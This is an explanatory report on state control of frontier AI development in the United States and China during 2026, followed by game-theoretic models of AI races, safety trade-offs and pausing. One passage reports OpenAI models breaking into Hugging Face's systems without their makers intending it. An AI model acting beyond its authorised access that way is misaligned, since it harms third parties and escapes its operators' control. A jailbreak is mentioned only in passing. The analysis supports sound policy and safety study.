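# State-controlled AI programmes: would they change the outcome of advanced AI, and would the leading powers stay ahead of rogue ones?

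## What is a state-controlled AI programme, and how close are today's programmes to being one?

A state-controlled AI programme is a project to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which a government decides the project's goals, staff, computers and use, regardless of who legally owns it. In late 2026, no project building frontier systems, the most capable AI systems at a given time, fits that description. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these systems in the United States, and companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build them in China. Both governments have begun to intervene in what these companies release and whom they serve, and the US government has asked at least two of them to hold back a line of research.

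It is unusual for companies to dominate a technology this important. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that public money drove the American discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. By contrast, private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The two figures are not exactly comparable because the public one leaves out military spending, but the private one is more than thirty times as large.

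The dispute over whether governments should take over more of AI development has two parts. The first is whether the arrival of advanced AI would go better or worse under state control. The second is whether the leading powers would stay far enough ahead of a reckless or hostile state to keep it from causing a catastrophe. The leading powers are the states whose developers build the most capable AI, at present the United States, followed by China.

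### Four outcomes

Everyone claims to want broad benefit, an outcome in which AI raises output and speeds up research, and most people share in the gains. Markets may not spread the gains by themselves, which is one reason that in 2026 American politicians and executives discussed public ownership of shares in AI companies.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Semafor's *View*, a column on the US government's testing of AI models, notes that technologies usually become safe as people learn from accidents, as regulators and engineers did with aviation over decades. That approach is too dangerous if a single AI failure could be irreversible. The column leaves open whether the fear of losing control is justified.

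AI could lead to catastrophic misuse or war even if it works exactly as its users intend. People could use it to cripple another country's infrastructure or develop a weapon, for instance, or two states could fight over who will possess it.

Lasting domination by a few people also assumes that the AI obeys them. In this scenario, a government, a company or a small group inside either one gains enough technical superiority to impose its will on everyone else, and nobody can later dislodge it. Segal warns that companies that reached superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. A government with the same system would also have an army and a police force.

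Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. For example, keeping all the strongest models in one guarded government facility might make theft and misuse harder, but it would also give whoever commands the facility more power over everyone else.

### The scale of state control

State control is a matter of degree. Seven steps lead from light regulation to full state operation.

| Step | What the government decides | Real or proposed case |
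|---|---|---|
| Rules and testing | What checks a model faces before release | US testing of unreleased models, from June 2026 |
| Purchase contracts | The terms on which it buys AI for its own use | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2025–26 |
| Limits on users | Who may use a finished model | The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Equity stakes | Company policy, as far as its votes reach | The Chinese state AI fund's holding in DeepSeek |
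| Direction of research | Which problems researchers work on | The US request to pause cryptography research, 2026 |
| Single national project | The aims and organisation of one merged effort | A US commission's call for an AI "Manhattan Project", 2024 |
| State-run laboratory | Everything from hiring to use | The Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi |

The US tests new AI models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Developers may give officials access to a powerful new model for up to thirty days before other partners receive it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and electronic intelligence service, leads the group that designs the process. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, a report on remarks by the NSA's deputy director, the order makes the scheme voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. The White House later exempted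 open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

It is unclear how voluntary the scheme is in practice. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found no published criteria, no fixed timelines and no legal basis beyond government pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In July a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei does not name them, so the number of releases the government has stopped is unknown.

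A purchase contract gives a government a customer's leverage. Segal recounts how the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) notes, although Anthropic's model Claude was then supporting American military operations in Iran. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing its terms but could not make it train a different model.

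Export law proved much stronger. On 12 June 2026, three days after the public launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models. The directive included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be certain of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, traced the order to the Commerce Department's national-security export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of such powers on an AI model.

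Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic added that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The shutdown lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted release the same summer.

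The US government held no shares in Anthropic when it did this, and owning shares might have given it less power. In 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. That deal has served as a model in talks about AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months before the idea became a public controversy in June 2026. By July the talks were about a 5% stake in OpenAI, with other laboratories to offer similar stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and reported that a deal would likely need an act of Congress.

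Little has come of the talks about a government stake in AI companies. Most of the industry beyond OpenAI disliked the idea, according to Semafor, and *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, in The Next Web, cites an unnamed source who said that Anthropic and the administration had held no such talks. When TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far larger stake, through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI firms, payable in shares. His bill would also give the government voting rights and board seats, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. With half the votes, a state could have a large say in choosing a company's managers and therefore its goals, while a 5% stake with no board seat would mostly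 bring in dividends. Axios points out that even the smaller stake would create a conflict of interest, because the government would profit from models whose release it is supposed to judge.

Most recently, the United States has moved towards directing research. VandeHei reports that since the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that only tightly defined teams continue the research, in close coordination with the agency.

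On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic answered in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. VandeHei considers it unclear whether all the laboratories paused. On the public evidence, the government asked for a pause and the companies decided whether to comply, which is much weaker control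 than commanding a research programme.

Neither leading power has taken the last two steps with its frontier developers. A single national project would merge a country's leading developers into one effort under government direction. The nearest official proposal came in November 2024, when a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Washington may insist on a monopoly if the companies' models become powerful enough, according to *AI wars*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times. State-run AI laboratories already exist, but they are behind the frontier. One of them, the Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute, has released its Falcon language models since 2023. In codebreaking, the US government does have a first-rate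 organisation of its own, the NSA. Tens of thousands of military staff, civilians and contractors work at its compound in Maryland, some of them with highly classified tools.

### China's position

The financing of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, suggests that Chinese AI is less of a state programme than outsiders often assume. In June 2026 The Wire China reported that the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was finalising talks to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which closed that month at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). A different state fund, the one for semiconductors, was rumoured to be leading the round, but instead the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, interprets this as a way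 for him to keep control of the firm.

The terms still favoured the state. Other investors had to enter through a partnership that Liang manages, without votes and with their money locked in for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the state AI fund was the one exception, investing directly and keeping its voting rights. A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the participants included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* list the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom alongside private firms such as Tencent. Beijing thus has a vote inside DeepSeek, a form of influence that Washington has only discussed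 having at OpenAI. None of these reports shows the state choosing DeepSeek's research, and Liang told investors that the company cared only about making its models more intelligent.

Beijing controls leading AI staff more tightly than it controls shares in their companies. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September some executives' spouses and children needed approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Similar rules have long applied to nuclear scientists and managers of state firms. They now extend to start-up founders because most of China's top AI researchers emerged at technology giants and private start-ups.

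China is also moving to limit who may use its models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials discussed curbs on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The controls would apply to the transfer of the underlying technology, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing. The American restriction on foreign users during those nineteen days in June was harsher than China's proposed controls.

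Both countries are still some way from state control under the four-part definition. Companies still hire the researchers, run the training and set most of the goals. Both governments limit the use of models, but China is somewhat closer to state control because it also restricts the movements of key staff and holds voting rights in a leading developer.

### Leading, lagging and rogue

This scale does not measure how capable a state's AI is or how carefully the state behaves. A lagging programme is one whose best systems are clearly weaker than the leaders', whatever its intentions. A rogue programme is a lagging programme run by a state that rejects the safety rules or restraints the leading powers accept. "Rogue" here describes the state's conduct, not an AI system that has escaped its makers.

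Most states that lag in AI are not rogue. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to become strong in some part of the AI supply chain and so depend less on Washington and Beijing. They trail because they lack chips, energy and capital, though the size of the gaps depends on how they are measured. A shortage of these resources does not suggest that a state is reckless.

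Being ahead also does not make a developer careful. In July 2026, models from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had not intended the attack, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. A government laboratory at the frontier could make the same mistake. This matters for policy because a lead (the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability) can protect only against those behind, not against the leader's own accidents.

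Whether a state counts as "rogue" also depends on which restraints the leading powers themselves accept, and so far they accept few. American testing is formally voluntary and exempts open-weight models. In late September the large American companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security. That month Trump rejected calls from AI executives to slow development, citing competition with China. A state that refused all such restraints today would be refusing rules that the leading powers could drop whenever they felt their rivals were catching up.

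## How does a race change the care each programme takes?

In AI research, a race is a competition in which each side gives up some safety to finish sooner. The amount depends on how many competitors there are, how much each fears the others' success and what they know about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of these factors. Later researchers have added luck, repeated rounds and the option of pausing.

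### The basic model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Armstrong and colleagues draw c at random for each team, with all values between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

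The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e is 0, and no more than a disaster when e is 1.

The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with lowering safety. At μ = 0.5, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by choosing a safety level 0.5 lower. At μ = 5, a team could be so far ahead that no rival would catch it even by dropping every precaution.

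Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The researchers thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

Since all the teams are then in the same position, they choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s, while losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − e)s, so each extra win is worth es. The expected gain is εes/μ. The cost is an additional disaster risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, and that happens at

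s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

The number of teams matters only when multiplied by the enmity between them, so doubling the enmity does as much damage as doubling the number of teams.

### Fewer racers, more enmity

Suppose μ is 0.5 and no racer knows its own capability or anyone else's. Three companies with an enmity of 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, so the disaster risk is 0.67. If they merge into two programmes with the same enmity, the risk falls to 0.50. But if the two programmes belong to hostile states with an enmity of 1, the risk is 0.75, so state control can raise the risk even when it reduces the number of racers.

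These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure e or μ for a real programme, so comparing them is more useful than their exact values. Two programmes are exactly as dangerous as the three companies if their enmity is 0.75, so merging the three into two reduces the danger only if it raises enmity by less than half.

There is reason to expect more enmity between governments than between companies. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that enmity can come from an existing rivalry or from the harm that losing would do to a state's security. They think the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. However, American and Chinese AI companies already work under governments that see each other as rivals, so state control might raise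 enmity by less than the step from 0.5 to 1.

Enmity also depends on what the loser gets. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a pledge by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits. The loser then misses out on less, so the pledge affects safety in the same way as a fall in enmity. Suppose the two hostile states promised to give half of the prize to causes that each state valued 0.6 times as much as keeping the money. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, their effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.625, and the risk in the example from 0.75 to 0.60. The promise would be hard to enforce, because the winner might become powerful enough to ignore it.

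### What the racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. They compare the no-information case with two others.

With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A strong team expects to win, so it would bear the consequences of its own carelessness. A weak team is likely to lose, so it has less reason to be careful.

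With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's safety depends on its gap to the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, or complete safety if the gap is at least e.

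The table gives the disaster risk in all three cases, with μ = 0.5 as before.

| Racers | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, e = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Two programmes, e = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Two hostile states, e = 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Two hostile states are the most dangerous combination in every column, though the margin is small when each team knows only its own capability. The race is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Whether private or public information is the next safest depends on enmity and on μ. When skill matters a great deal, private information is safer, because the winner is then careless only if every team is weak, whereas with public information it is enough for the two strongest teams to be close in capability.

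The result depends partly on the original model's assumption that luck plays no role. The highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a contest between two states in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains little and both states are careful. Public information is then safer than private information, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive and the states are bitter enemies.

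Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have calmed that race, whereas the public launch of Sputnik, when the two countries were close in the space race, sped up the American satellite programme. These cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it. The cases also mostly show that states sped up, which doesn't establish that engineers became careless.

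In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can react to each other by speeding up, pausing or resuming at any time. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can break a pause and build a larger lead before its rival responds. Hidden capabilities therefore make restraint harder to sustain, and Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency is valuable. This conflicts with the earlier advice to keep capabilities secret, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. Real programmes run for years, so the later model seems the better guide here. If a state moved its AI work into a classified facility, others would take longer to notice that it had sped up.

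### What this means for weak programmes

The basic model seems reassuring about lagging programmes at first. When each team knows only its own capability, the least capable team takes the least care but never wins. Between two hostile states, a programme with a capability of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.05, while one with a capability of 0.5 chooses 0.25. The stronger programme still has the higher score, so the weaker one's low safety level never affects the outcome.

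On this account, when information is public, a large enough lead frees the leading programme from pressure to reduce safety. If e is 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.5 ahead chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity but acknowledge that it could vary. If enmities differ and information is public, the follower's enmity is the one that matters, because the leader is trying not to tempt the follower into overtaking. A leader 0.1 ahead of a friendly follower with an enmity of 0.1 can choose complete safety, but the leader's safety drops to 0.1 if the follower's enmity is 1. A hostile state close behind would therefore make even a well-meaning leader reckless.

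The reassuring conclusion about distant followers depends on an assumption in a footnote by Armstrong and colleagues that only the winning team's AI can cause a disaster. They reason that a team whose AI causes a disaster first has, in effect, won. This makes sense if the danger begins only when a team wins the race, but not if a weaker system can also do great harm or if the losing programme carries on afterwards.

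Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the loser's precautions also count towards overall safety. Both states then become less careful. If the two hostile states in the no-information example share responsibility for safety equally, each one's safety level falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the disaster risk rises from 0.75 to 0.875. Each state's precautions still slow it down as much as before, but they now cover only half of the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that states that are less concerned about a disaster make their rivals less careful too. They suspect that autocracies are less concerned, in which case a democracy would choose a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy.

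The effect of a follower's distance on risk can also depend on how hostile it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of two states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. The follower to worry about is therefore a hostile one with a real chance of winning, though it may become more careful once it has caught up.

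### Is there a finish line, and does safety always cost speed?

The original model has a single winner and a single moment of danger. AI may not develop that way, because a programme can release one system after another and a rival can catch up later. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. In it, a safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and in institutions, rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm's AI exceeds that threshold, and the risk grows with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

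In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to let capabilities run ahead of safety. When the risk is low, both race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up, even without a regulator. Faster safety research and more patience also make firms more likely to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, though whether states would stop depends on more than these incentives.

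Even in the careful equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up. This adds no danger in the model, because the danger depends only on the most capable system. Fudenberg and Koh make nearly the same assumption about weak programmes as Armstrong and colleagues did.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race in which a catastrophe can start at any laboratory. Each laboratory gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's example, three laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come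 from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and are not estimates of the real danger. The large difference between racing and coordination therefore depends on the assumptions.

In Gan's model, a laboratory can take computing power for safety research from its customers as well as from capability research. If every laboratory raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. Slowing down helps much more, because safety knowledge also takes time to accumulate. Gan therefore expects little from the American companies' voluntary agreement of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

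Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. Two governments could in principle share findings this way, but hostile states seem unlikely to. Gan also warns that published findings reach foreign rivals.

More money can also ease the conflict between safety and speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between the two. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they can use the extra money to spend more on safety too. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do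 them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

This is a point in favour of state control, since a government could both reduce the number of developers and pay for more safety work. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a summary of the same research, a public project that put safety before speed could also make private rivals more cautious. The benefit depends on the government's aim, because a government that joined the race to beat an enemy would put speed before safety.

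### Repeated rounds and the chance of getting caught

In evolutionary models, players tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate a perfect strategy, and researchers work out which behaviour spreads. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to an AI race with many rounds. In each round, a player develops AI either safely or unsafely. An unsafe player moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in the paper's main example, and avoids the cost of precautions. But it risks a setback that wipes out its gains, and in any round others may find out, in which case it earns nothing for that round. Some players always behave safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move.

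In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two careful players share the prize, as do two reckless ones. The reckless pair reach it 1.5 times as fast but may lose it to a setback, so the careful pair do better if the probability of a setback is above 33%. But a reckless player facing a careful one takes the whole prize, and this temptation is strong enough for unsafe behaviour to spread whenever the probability is below 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour therefore spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were careful. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is useful in this range. Below 33%, they would let players take risks, although their measure of welfare leaves out bystanders.

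The chance of getting caught makes little difference in a short race. In the paper's example, the prize is 10,000 and the market is worth 4 per round, so 100 rounds bring in only 400 in total. In a race of a million rounds, total income far exceeds the prize, and the threat of losing that income keeps most players acting safely once either detection or a setback is likely enough. Inspections that take away only a cheat's current income would therefore do little to restrain a programme that expected a decisive victory soon. They might do even less to restrain a state-controlled programme, which can rely on taxes if it loses its customers.

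More competitors make the short race worse because it becomes more likely that at least one is reckless. How they are connected also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled networks where a few players have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour was much less common than in a population where everyone is equally connected. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected developers. This relies on others copying those developers, and a state that has already rejected their rules may not.

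An experiment with people gives these models some empirical support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as competing companies. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Players who won or tied could lose all their earnings to a setback. The risk rose with how often they had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

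People often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum risk was 90%. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor a participant's general attitude to risk made a significant difference. The strongest predictor was the opponent's last move, with people more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment is modest evidence that a follower cuts corners to catch up. It cannot show how a government would act when the disaster would be shared, because a player's setback in the game hurt nobody else.

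## Are states bound to race?

States are bound to race if each does better by racing no matter what its rival does. Two papers disagree about whether the fear of a shared catastrophe can change this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that two rivals race however terrible the catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that pausing is the best choice for both if the catastrophe would be terrible enough. Both models assume that the disaster hurts the winner and the loser equally, so that assumption can't explain the disagreement.

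### Two kinds of dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whether or not the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. To avoid a race, states in a prisoner's dilemma need an agreement that punishes cheating, whereas states in a trust dilemma mainly need good evidence of each other's intentions.

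In a 2025 paper, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, treat the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. According to Tan's summary, they find that restraint becomes stable once the harm from an AGI with the wrong aims exceeds the advantage of building AGI first, because each state then wants to hold back if the other does.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that states already face a trust dilemma. According to Roussel and colleagues, they reason that a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. The two papers disagree more about the size of the danger than about the logic. The danger can also affect what governments do only if they believe in it.

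### A model in which pausing can pay

Roussel and colleagues model two states trying to build superintelligence, each of which either races or pauses. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing means putting safety first for a time. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so it runs no such risk, and it can still win.

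The capability gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and the size of the economy in a single number, which is 0 when the two states are equal. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much that gap matters. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning the race. With a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the leader's chance is 88%. Racing while the other state pauses helps a state as much as a 0.15 improvement in the gap.

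A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage: 0 if the loser does just as well as the winner and 1 if the winner takes everything. Loss of control is worth −C to both states. A state with safety level s, facing a rival with safety level r, therefore expects

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here, a disaster is worse than losing to a bitter enemy whenever C is above 0, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it never was. This table gives a state's expected payoff against an equal rival when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

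| Choices | C = 1 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. When C is 4, racing is better only if the rival races, so each state's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to pause. Less trust is needed as C rises and the disaster gets worse. When C is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to do the same, but when C is 4, a 31% chance is enough.

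The appendix gives exact thresholds. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, with s now fixed at the racing level of 0.85. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

and it prefers to pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

For the equal states in the table, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, both may pause or both may race (Trust), and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

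### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Subversion, the fourth world, arises only between unequal states. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and C is 2. The leader has a good chance of winning, so it gains little from extra speed and mainly wants to avoid a disaster. If the follower races, the leader's expected payoff is 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing. If both pause, the follower has only a 12% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.12. Racing while the leader pauses raises its chance to 38% and its expected payoff to 0.21.

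The leader's restraint still makes everyone safer. The risk of losing control falls from 15% if both states race to 5.7% if only the follower does, because the follower usually loses. But restraint also makes the leader much more likely to be defeated.

The next table shows how the thresholds for C depend on what is at stake and how predictable the race is. When C is between the two figures for equal states, both may pause if they trust each other. When C is between the two figures for unequal states, the leader pauses and the follower races.

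| Conditions | Equal states: both race below | Equal states: both pause above | Leader 0.2 ahead: both race below | Leader 0.2 ahead: both pause above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Thus, when C is high enough, a lead removes the need for trust, because the leader will pause anyway and the follower knows it. Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize both make pausing easier. W depends partly on how badly the loser expects the winner to behave.

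A follower that is 0.5 behind instead of 0.2 is no more careful. It keeps racing until C reaches about 4.1, because it has almost no chance of winning otherwise. But its chance of overtaking a leader that has paused falls to 3%, and the risk of disaster falls to 0.4%. This suggests that the leading powers could be patient with a rogue programme that is far behind.

That conclusion, like Armstrong and colleagues' reassurance about distant followers, depends on the loser giving up, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might not. Their model also leaves out anything the leader could do to stop the follower, such as sabotage, and has the states choose only once.

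Another generous assumption is that careful work removes the danger completely. If careful work only cut the risk from 15% to 10%, the same reasoning would raise the lower threshold for equal states from 1.6 to 2.5. The 15% is itself Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

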